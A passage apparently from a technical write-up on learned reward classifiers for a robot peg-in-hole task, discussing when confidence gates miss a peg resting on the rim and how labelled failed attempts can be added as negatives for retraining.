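The reweighting formula is less reliable when a robot practises for hours without a penalty for leaving its initial policy. The robot can then fail in ways the cloned policy never did, so the designer would have to repeat the check on later attempts. A confidence gate like the one Yang and colleagues use in RARM may withhold reward from unfamiliar movements, but it would probably miss a peg on the rim, as STDR's gates would.

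The mistake about drawers may not carry over, because a reward for one peg and one hole doesn't have to interpret an instruction. It could return if the block had two holes and all five recordings used the left one, since the recordings wouldn't show whether the peg had to go in the left hole or could go in either. Re-rendering could address this only in a simulator, and only if the designer could remove the evidence of the wrong insertion. It wouldn't help with the rim, because the peg is the object the robot is supposed to move. For a real arm, the more practical remedy is to add the labelled attempts from the check to the classifier's training data as negatives, then collect new attempts to retest it.
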